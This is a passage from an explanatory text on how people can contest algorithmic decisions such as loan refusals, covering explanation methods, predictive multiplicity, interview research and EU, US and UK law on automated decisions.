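Freiesleben and colleagues pair three kinds of explanation with the intuitions they might contradict. Two of them, counterfactuals and LIME, appeared in the loan example. The third, an *anchor*, is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same decision in similar cases.

| Explanation | Intuition | What a clash proves if the intuition is right |
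|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | The decision is wrong for her or for the similar person |
| LIME | More of this should never count against anyone | The model's estimate is wrong for someone like her |
| Anchor | These facts are enough to approve someone | The decision is wrong for someone like her |

Applied to the German tree, the first row implies that either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382 is a mistake. The applicant would like the mistake to be the refusal, but perhaps the lender should have refused both. The intuition can't always be right, because any threshold separates people who are nearly identical. For example, the loan formula approves someone with the applicant's income and missed payment if her debt ratio is 26.6 per cent, but refuses her if it is 26.7 per cent.

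The second row is weaker still, since a model can misjudge someone's chances and still make the right decision. In an invented example, the true chance of repayment equals some number x, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model estimates the chance as 2 − 2x when x is at least 0.5, so its estimate falls as the true chance rises. For someone with x = 0.6, the model estimates 0.8. LIME would correctly show that the model has the relationship backwards, but both the estimate and the true chance are above the threshold, so approval is still the correct decision.

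The third result needs a qualification. If the applicant herself meets the conditions in the intuition, and those conditions are enough for approval, her own refusal is wrong, not just somebody else's. Freiesleben and colleagues avoid this case because the person in their counterexample does not meet the conditions. But in the applicant's case, the intuition alone would show that the refusal was wrong and the anchor would add nothing, so their doubts about the value of the explanation still apply.

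They conclude that such clashes are a weak signal, because almost every model is wrong about somebody. An applicant can still cite such a clash when asking for a review.

### Correcting the record

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can overturn a decision. The simplest is evidence that the lender has a fact wrong. If the applicant proves that her true details are x and not x̃, and the model would decide differently on x, the lender should change its decision. In the invented loan example, she proves that she missed no payments, the lender recalculates her score as 39, and she gets the loan.

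Their proof assumes that the model makes epistemically correct decisions. Nobody has compared the loan formula with repayment records, so the correction does not prove that 39 is a good score or that approving her is wise. But the lender can't reject the correction by doubting the formula, because it relied on that formula to refuse her.

Correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. If the lender recorded the applicant's income as 40 thousand when it was 42 thousand, the correction lowers her debt ratio to 33.3 per cent and raises her score to 33, but she is still refused. To find out in advance whether a correction would change the decision, she needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, which would let her run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

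### Adding what the model left out

The lender's facts may also all be correct but leave out an important one. The formula ignores savings, for example, and the applicant might prove that she has enough to repay the whole loan. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces drafts and a version history that show her writing the essay herself. They consider such evidence the closest most people can get to showing that a decision is normatively wrong.

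They support it with a theorem. If a lender could predict perfectly from whatever information it had, they argue, using more information would never lead it to make more wrong decisions on average. This is true if the lender approves applicants who have at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose the threshold is 83 per cent and 90 of 100 similar applicants would repay. The lender approves all 100 and makes ten mistakes. It then learns that 50 of them have savings and will all repay, while only 40 of the other 50 will. Since 80 per cent is below its threshold, it refuses the second group and makes 40 mistakes by turning away people who would have repaid.

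If a bad loan costs five times what a good one earns, the lender is still better off, because its losses fall from 50 units to 40. So more evidence serves the lender's aims but can produce more wrong refusals. The case for letting an applicant submit evidence of her own savings still holds, but the risk of more wrong refusals is a reason against letting a lender use the same argument to collect ever more data about everyone.

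The lender has no formula that includes savings, so nobody can simply recalculate the score. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the two sides would have to negotiate. They think the lender should be most willing to do so when its model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person.

### When equally good models disagree

The third kind of evidence is *predictive multiplicity*, which occurs when equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a program starts from, and repeating it with different choices produces a different model that performs about as well overall. The loan formula has no such alternatives, because the managers chose its weights by hand. But suppose the lender replaces it with a trained model that refuses the applicant, then trains ten models the same way and finds that three approve her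 and seven refuse her.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

For the applicant, this gives an estimate of at least a 30 per cent chance that a model picked at random from the ten is wrong about her. Seven of the models are wrong if approval is correct, and three are wrong if refusal is correct.

This looks like a strong argument for the applicant if three assumptions hold. Her details must be correct. The lender must have had no good reason to prefer the model it used, such as better results with later borrowers. The models must also be a random sample, because otherwise either side could train hundreds and present the ten that suit it.

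Ten models are also too few for a precise estimate. If the lender trained thousands more, the share that approve her could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues note that small samples tend to make the estimated bound too low.

A more serious difficulty is that the 30 per cent is the chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her, before the lender has chosen one. Once the lender has used a model to refuse her, the refusal is either right or wrong. If it was right, the three mistaken models are ones the lender did not use. So she can say that the lender's way of choosing a model would give someone with her details the wrong answer at least three times in ten, but not that her own refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

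To learn more about the refusal itself, the lender would have to find past borrowers whom seven of the ten models would have refused, and see how many repaid. If 90 per cent did and its threshold for approval is 83 per cent, it should approve her even though most of the models would refuse her.

The bound can never exceed 50 per cent, because it is the smaller of two shares, so it can't by itself show that a decision is more likely to be wrong than right. Agreement among models doesn't show that a decision is right either, since ten models that all use cost as a measure of need might pass over the same sick patient.

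Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to tell people how much similar models disagreed about their case. Such disagreement seems a good reason for a human to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than a corrected record.

### Which mistakes counterfactuals miss

A lender that gives each refused applicant one counterfactual, a change that would have led to approval, will often choose one that doesn't help the applicant challenge the decision. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debts and income is out of date. She can spot the error if the bank tells her that she needed a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, because her actual ratio is already below it. But if the bank tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough, she learns nothing about the error. Showing her the record would reveal it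 more reliably.

In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the explanation, the prediction would change if he were not vegan. The pattern makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. To make this argument, he has to know about diet, anaemia and his own illness. He can start from the counterfactual, but he needs his diagnosis as evidence to overrule the prediction.

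Some counterfactuals reveal discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be sufficient grounds for demanding that an employer revoke its decision, even if a smaller change would also have led to an interview. This does not really conflict with the results on nearby errors, because Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections and ask only whether the decision-maker judged the person accurately. An applicant can show that an employer used a forbidden reason without showing that she was the best candidate.

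Finding the right counterfactual can take many attempts. A model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if only her race or only her gender were changed, but interview her if she were a white man. With n characteristics that should not affect the decision, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An organisation that chooses which results to report can easily leave out the damaging one.

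Huang and Grote therefore propose letting affected people run a limited number of cases of their own choice through the model. If the second lender refused an applicant because of her postcode but blamed her income in its letter, she could show with a single query that the letter gave a false reason.

But she would have to think of trying it. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers, who know the system and have seen earlier challenges, could help people choose their queries. They admit that this costs money, that some people will use what they learn to game the system, and that unlimited queries could reveal private data or the model itself. They leave open how much expense and risk is acceptable. A lender could start with the cheapest part, a form that recalculates the score when an applicant changes one of the recorded facts.

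### Would she only be challenging an approximation?

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues more broadly that LIME and SHAP explanations cannot support a genuine challenge, because someone who disputes one is challenging only an approximation of the model, built by a different system using different logic. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, similarly call explainable AI "fool's gold" and prefer interpretable models despite their drawbacks.

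This objection, like Rudin's to imitations of black boxes, is right about LIME. If the applicant proves that LIME's weight for income is absurd, the lender can reply that the error is in LIME and not in the lending model. The objection is less convincing about SHAP, which divides up differences in the model's own outputs, and it does not apply to a counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the model again.

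The objection also overlooks that people usually want to challenge a decision, and even a rough explanation can help them do that. If LIME leads the applicant to check her payment record and she finds an error, her evidence is the bank's letter, so it does not matter how well LIME imitated the model.

Leonelli proposes replacing such explanations with a system in which experts set out the relevant facts and how they depend on one another in a Bayesian network, a diagram with probabilities attached. A language model would read a person's application and pass the facts to the network, which would do the reasoning. Someone refused a benefit could then point to the exact step she disagreed with, such as the treatment of her residency. The system remains a proposal, and he acknowledges that translating language into the network's terms is an unsolved problem. If the language model misread "I worked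 until June" as "employed", the claimant would again need to see and correct the record.

### What 21 people asked for

Research on what people need to contest a decision has mostly been theoretical. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term guests. They sent each person a fictional letter in which their own city said it had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and mentioned that an AI system had helped. The system was based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed.

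Participants also received an information sheet with a SHAP-style explanation. It listed numbers such as +3.87 for the street and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. They were not satisfied and wanted to know what they had done wrong and what proof the city had. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

The participants' next step would have depended on their situation. Someone who had broken the rules would accept the warning if the city showed good evidence, and someone with a licence could produce it. Someone who had never rented out the home would have the hardest task, because it is difficult to prove that guests did not stay there. Some participants began to question the system itself, but only in this last situation.

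People who knew little about AI mostly did not care how the system worked, because they could not see how to use the information. People with experience of fairness in AI wanted details of the model and its development. Nearly everyone wanted information that was short and relevant to their own case.

Participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen, and many wanted an independent third party who understood both law and technology. They thought challenging the system itself would work better if the people affected acted together, partly because a group could compare cases and find repeated errors. They thought it was unfair that they had to correct the city's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for their time.

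The interviews show what questions people raise, but not how common each view is. All 21 participants had university degrees, and none faced a real penalty. A few said they would not have read the information sheet if the interview had not required it, so real recipients may ask for even less information about the system.

### Reasons for the rule

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that affected people need to know the aims and values behind a system as well as how it works, which fits the demand for reasons and proof. One of their examples is a sheet for jobseekers about a planned Austrian system for rating their employability. The sheet would set out arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm them.

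Explaining why a factor counts would help people decide what kind of challenge to make. If the loan applicant learns why the lender counts missed payments, she may accept the reason and check her record. Or she may reject it and complain to the managers or a regulator, since the officer handling her file can't change the formula.

Kolářová and Schmude also hope that good justifications will make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. That is a risk as well as a benefit, because an organisation could state attractive values and still use a formula that does not work. They propose that one of their sheets could come with a second sheet showing whether the system meets its stated principles. Without the second sheet, a jobseeker would have to trust the agency's claim that it does.

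### Who ends up doing the work

Even a good process for contesting decisions helps only the people who use it. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a year because of false records. If one in ten complains and the lender corrects 80 per cent of those cases, 920 people are still wrongly refused. Those who complain will probably be the people with time, confidence and good paperwork. Leonelli notes that the people most exposed to such decisions are often the least able to contest them.

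Kolářová and Schmude make a similar point about cookie notices. People are expected to protect their own privacy each time a notice appears, and many click whatever makes it disappear. Kolářová and Schmude conclude that institutions, not the people they govern, should be responsible for checking whether automated decisions are correct and legitimate.

This is a strong objection to relying on explanations alone, and Robodebt, which left people to find their old payslips, illustrates it well. People should still be able to object to decisions about them, because some mistakes are visible only to them. The lender should confirm missed payments with the bank before it refuses anyone, and still show each applicant what it recorded. It should also not treat a low number of complaints as evidence that its decisions are accurate.

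### What a reviewer needs

A right to a review is worth little if the reviewer can't change anything. Each ground for a challenge requires a different power.

| Her ground | Her evidence | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The missed payment is not hers | A letter from her previous bank | Correct the file and score her again |
| The formula ignores her savings | Savings statements | Depart from the score |
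| Similar models disagree about her | The lender's test results | Decide on the file without the model |
| The model uses her postcode | Two runs that differ only in postcode | Decide without the postcode and report the model to the managers |

A reviewer authorised only to check the arithmetic would find 40, 35 and 1 on the applicant's file, get 31 again and confirm the refusal.

Reviewers also need time. If reading a file takes 15 minutes and calling the old bank takes 25, then 200 challenges a week require about 133 hours of work, or more than three full-time staff. A lender that assigns only one person effectively rules out making all the calls.

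Finally, the reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the decision she is reviewing. The lender's database shows a missed payment because the applicant's bank reported one. A credit bureau may have the same record from the same bank. Two copies of one report don't confirm each other, so the reviewer has to ask the bank for its original account history. Like the loan officer, she should probably form her own view of the file before she sees the score.

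If the bank did confuse two customers, the reviewer also needs to check the other customer's record. It probably shows one missed payment too few, and that customer is unlikely to complain.

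## What the law requires

Whether a lender must give its reviewers these powers depends on where the applicant lives and how much of the decision a person made. We can compare the rules by asking who must explain what to whom, whether the explanation has to be faithful, whether anyone has to validate the system, and what the affected person can do next.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation's introduction is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract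 or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15 gives people a right to see the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "solely" could leave an applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation, because a credit bureau might argue that it only calculates scores while the lender argues that its staff make the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice largely prevented this in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a German credit bureau. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

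But if the loan officer really weighs the 31 against other facts and often departs from it, the refusal is probably her own decision. Applicants could still ask for the data held about them but might have no right to learn how the formula used it. This would matter less if people could reliably report their own reasons, but the experiments with stockings and photographs suggest they may not be able to.

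### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading judgment on "meaningful information" is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic behind her score. The bureau had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from saying more. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the bureau's explanation was not enough for her to understand her score.

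For example, suppose a bureau rates a person's age, sex and address out of ten and averages the three ratings. Someone who gets 9 for age, 9 for sex and 0 for address averages 6. If the bureau tells her only that the three ratings count equally, she cannot know that her address lowered her score.

The bureau gave CK nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the data used, the formula, the value the bureau gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information.

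The Vienna court wanted checks because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had refused her based on the assessment it was sent. The court reasoned that the right of access would be useless if organisations could supply incorrect information without anyone being able to tell.

### "Actually applied"

The CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to how her data was used. If the profile that led to her refusal differed from the one she had been shown, the bureau had to explain how it had arrived at the profile used to refuse her. The second lender's letter, which gives income as the reason for a refusal caused by a postcode, would clearly fail this test.

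The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Sending someone a complex formula does not meet this requirement, and neither does describing every step of the calculation. An organisation must still provide an explanation even if its system is complicated.

It is less certain that sending only the four-term loan formula would be insufficient, since the judges were discussing complex formulas. But a letter containing only the formula would leave the applicant to do the sum herself, and it would not mention that another bank had reported the missed payment. The plain-language letter, with the formula available on request, is a much safer way to comply.

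The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation and, as noted earlier, a lender can choose one that does not lead the applicant to the error. The right to a copy of her data partly makes up for this weakness, because she can see the record itself.

The bureau has to tell CK the truth about its procedure, but the judgment did not adopt the expert's list or give her a right to enough information to check the explanation herself. She may need an authority or a court to find out whether it is true. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary by the court's press office, notes that the Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the national court. So the Vienna court still had to decide what the bureau must tell her, more than five years after the Austrian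 ruling in her favour.

### Trade secrets and untested scores

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not decide this in advance. An organisation that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

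This seems a good compromise. A lender with a valuable formula doesn't have to publish it, but can't avoid scrutiny by calling it secret. The authority that receives the formula can also run the applicant's figures through it and compare the result with her letter, which she could not do alone.

Nobody in the case had to show that the bureau's score predicted whether people pay their phone bills, so CK could receive a complete and faithful explanation of a score that predicts nothing. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introduction, calls for "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" in profiling, but recitals guide the interpretation of a law and do not create duties by themselves.

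### Proposals to change the GDPR

These rights may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law. As proposed, one would allow a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. That would make it easier for a lender to automate refusals, though the applicant would keep her right to contest them.

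The member states' governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), their version would help organisations deal with excessive requests for data. A request could count as excessive if the organisation can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example where someone sends many near-identical requests purely to cause harm. This should not affect one applicant asking about one refusal. If a group of applicants each send the same request to compare their cases, an organisation might argue that the requests are excessive, although the example describes repeated requests from one person.

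None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Articles 15 and 22 apply as they stand until the two sides adopt a common text.

### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, so the lender is the deployer and its managers answer for it.

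As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system, in this case the loan officers, be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

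These articles come closer to requiring validation than anything in the GDPR. They also reflect the different information that operators and applicants need. Awareness may not achieve much, though, since in the experiments on apartment prices people did better when a message pointed out a specific oddity they could check.

The Act probably would not cover the lender's current formula, because its introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the managers chose the four weights by hand. The Robodebt calculation would presumably be excluded for the same reason. If the lender replaced its formula with a trained neural network, the Act would apply. The GDPR applies to both kinds of automated decision.

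*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties in Chapter III, including Articles 13 to 15. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The reasons given include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

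The amendment also weakens a duty that directly affects operators. Organisations used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that they now only have to support staff in developing that knowledge, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### Has the right to an explanation started?

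Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people their own right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

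This right also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer made the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It also leaves more room for rationalisation than the GDPR does after CK's case. An officer has to describe the system's role, but could present whatever best supports the refusal as the "main elements" of the decision. A court might well interpret "meaningful" as requiring a faithful explanation, as the judges did with the same word in the GDPR.

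Many summaries mention only that the EU has delayed the high-risk rules, which makes it easy to assume that Article 86 is delayed too. The text points the other way:

1. The AI Act applies generally from 2 August 2026.
2. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III.
3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows.
4. The amendment sets no new date for Article 86.

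So Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms the general principle that the amendment changes only the dates of obligations it specifically addresses. Before the amendment, a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the same date for Article 86.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the European Parliament and Council of the EU have postponed. A lender could argue that no credit system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, so Article 86 cannot apply to one before then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already describes the systems concerned, and that lawmakers could have listed Article 86 among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay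 it.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems introduced before the Chapter III date only if someone significantly changes the systems' design after that date. Read literally, this would exempt a lender that installs a system in 2026 and never changes it, even after 2027. However, the amendment's introduction describes the provision as a grace period for systems already on the market and focuses on what providers must do, which counts against the literal reading. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

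A court will have to settle these points. Until then, an applicant who wants an explanation of an automated decision is better off relying on the GDPR.

### The reasons an American lender must give

The American and British rules below are described as they stood in 2025, unless a later date appears. Anyone relying on them in December 2026 should check for changes, especially to federal guidance and state laws.

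The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The regulation expressly makes failure to reach a qualifying score an insufficient explanation, so a lender could not lawfully give "you scored 31 and needed 36" as the only reason.

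The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If a scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car against her, the lender has to say so, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. This rules out most rationalisations, because the lender must give the actual cause of the decision whether or not it sounds acceptable. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. "Missed payments" and "debts too high for income" could be enough, without figures or any indication of what would have changed the result. Lenders also have some freedom to decide which reasons are principal, as the study of credit refusal notices showed.

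Regulation B defines a class of "demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring systems, which lenders must develop from repayment data and regularly revalidate. A lender needs such a system if it wants to use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, and even then it may not count old age against her. A lender that doesn't use age this way may use a system based on judgement, so the invented formula would be allowed even though nobody has tested its weights.

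If the lender learned of the missed payment from a credit bureau, another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles the applicant to a free copy of her report and lets her dispute errors in it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider the loan once the record is corrected, so she may have to apply again.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised lenders that complex algorithms did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they could not just tick the nearest item on a sample form. The agency can withdraw this guidance without changing the law, so lenders should check whether it still stands. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it would survive a withdrawal.

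### Teachers who could not check their scores

American public bodies also have to follow the Constitution, which forbids them to deprive people of life, liberty or property without due process. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged the scores that the district used in deciding whom to dismiss. The scores were meant to measure how much teachers had improved their pupils' test results. A private company calculated them and kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could repeat the calculation. The district also did not correct mistakes promptly, because changing one teacher's score could alter the scores of others.

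A federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

The same judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use. In his view, the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools that produce only marginal results. On this approach, a teacher may be entitled to check that a score was calculated correctly, but not to have it calculated by a reliable method. Robodebt would have done well under that rule, because anyone with the figures could check its division by 26. A single trial court made the decision before any final verdict, so other courts need not follow it.

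### Loomis and the secret risk score

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, the secret risk score discussed earlier. A Wisconsin judge referred to the score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company would not reveal how it worked.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It noted that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records used for his score. This would have let him find a false entry, but not a badly chosen weight. The Houston teachers won more on this point, perhaps because their scores could largely determine whether they kept their jobs, whereas the Wisconsin court believed the judge would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

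The court did bar judges from making a score the deciding factor in a sentence, and it required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the score must also warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody had completed a study validating it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

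The warning is honest, but it leaves each judge to decide what to do with an unvalidated number. The requirement for independent reasons is also weaker than it looks, because a judge who relied mainly on the score can comply by citing the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. Those reasons might justify the sentence without having caused it, and if she presents them as what moved her, they are a rationalisation.

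### State laws on automated decisions

Some American states have gone further than federal law. Under the Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024, an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make an adverse decision about someone would have to state the principal reasons, let her correct false data and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. It would also have to assess the system's effects, including how it measures performance. These duties come close to meeting the refused applicant's needs. But the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and lawmakers expected to revisit it before then, so it may not have taken effect as passed.

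California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decisions in 2025. The rules give people a right to ask how a system used their data in a significant decision, and businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

### Safeguards in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction on fully automated decisions with a general permission, subject to safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

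For significant automated decisions, an organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her put her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are largely similar to those in Article 22 of the EU GDPR. The main difference is that a British lender no longer has to show that a contract, a law or consent permits the automation.

The Act requires "information about" a decision, which is vaguer than an explanation of the procedure actually applied. British courts may consider the judgment in CK's case, but it does not bind them. The ICO's draft guidance could clarify the requirement once it is final. Until then, a cautious lender would follow the European standard, since an inaccurate explanation would be hard to defend under the UK's general duty to use people's data fairly.

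### Why the law asks for reasons

All these rules assume that requiring reasons does some good. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes for which the law demands them:

1. To make decisions better and more just.
2. To give people due process, including a fair chance to challenge a decision.
3. To respect the people involved as autonomous human beings.
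4. To strengthen the decision-maker's authority, so that people accept the result.

They argue that explanations produced by software fail at the first two, may be unsuited to the third and do very well at the fourth. If they are correct, a legal right to an explanation could do affected people more harm than good.

On the first purpose, they argue that having to give reasons improves decisions by putting pressure on the person who decides. A judge who has to write an opinion slows down, worries about her reputation and avoids results she cannot defend, but a model is not under this pressure.

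This is true of the model itself, but people decide which model to use. A lender that has to print "postcode" on thousands of refusal letters has a reason to remove that factor from its model before anyone applies. Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors accept that designers and deployers might respond this way, but expect the effect to be small. The effect probably depends on the rule. Managers have something to fear if they must disclose the factors actually used, but not if they only have to provide a reasonable-sounding paragraph.

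On due process, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP give experts clues to investigate, not explanations in the legal sense. Most people would need an expert to interpret a SHAP chart, and the organisation supplying the chart may be their opponent. In the interviews about holiday rentals, people who received SHAP-style numbers asked for proof instead, which supports this argument. But the criticism applies to particular methods. If a lender tells an applicant that it counted one missed payment and would otherwise have approved her loan, she has what she needs to start a challenge. Software can produce that explanation without an expert.

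The third purpose raises the question of whether a machine can show respect for a person, which Wasserman Rozen and colleagues leave to philosophers. The question may not need an answer here, because the lender owes the applicant the explanation, whatever program drafts the letter. An employee who has checked the letter and will take the applicant's calls can treat her with respect. If nobody at the lender has read the letter, the objection that a machine cannot show respect is much stronger.

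The fourth purpose, authority, is the most worrying because a fluent explanation can make a decision acceptable whether or not it is right. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of several hundred papers, which found that research on using explanations to increase trust and persuade people had grown sharply, while research on showing how systems worked had levelled off or declined. Authority is a legitimate aim for a court that has earned it, but a lender with an untested formula has not, and a well-written letter could discourage people from finding out that the formula is untested.

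They also observe that the law does not always require reasons. Jurors give none, and the legal system restrains them in other ways, such as by making them deliberate together. This suggests that a legislature could rely more on testing and less on explanation for some automated decisions. But Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit that they offer no alternative to explanations. Testing alone also misses errors in an individual's record.

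Their case is therefore stronger against rules that accept any understandable explanation than against rules that require the actual factors behind the decision and give the person a way to respond.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who explains what to whom | Must the explanation be faithful? | Must anyone validate the system? | What the person can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The organisation explains to the affected person how it used her data in an automated decision | Yes: "actually applied" | No clear duty | Put her case, get human intervention, contest the decision |
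| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 (from December 2027 for credit) | The provider explains the system's output and limits to the deployer | The instructions must be correct | Largely: the system must be appropriately accurate | Nothing directly, but staff must be able to override the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 (formally since August 2026) | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the affected person | Probably, but untested | Not under this article | Use the explanation to pursue other legal rights |
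| US credit law | The lender gives the applicant its principal reasons | Yes: the factors actually used | Only if it uses age as a predictive factor | Dispute a credit report, apply again or sue |
| Houston teachers' case | A public employer may have to let teachers verify their scores | The score must be checkable | No | Challenge a dismissal |
| *State v. Loomis* | The report warns the judge about the score, and the judge gives independent reasons | Not clearly | No, but the report must mention the lack of local validation | Check the inputs and appeal the sentence |
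| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | The deployer gives the affected person its principal reasons | Implied | Partly, through impact assessments | Correct the data and appeal |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The organisation gives the affected person information about the decision | Not expressly | No clear duty | Put her case, get human intervention, contest the decision |
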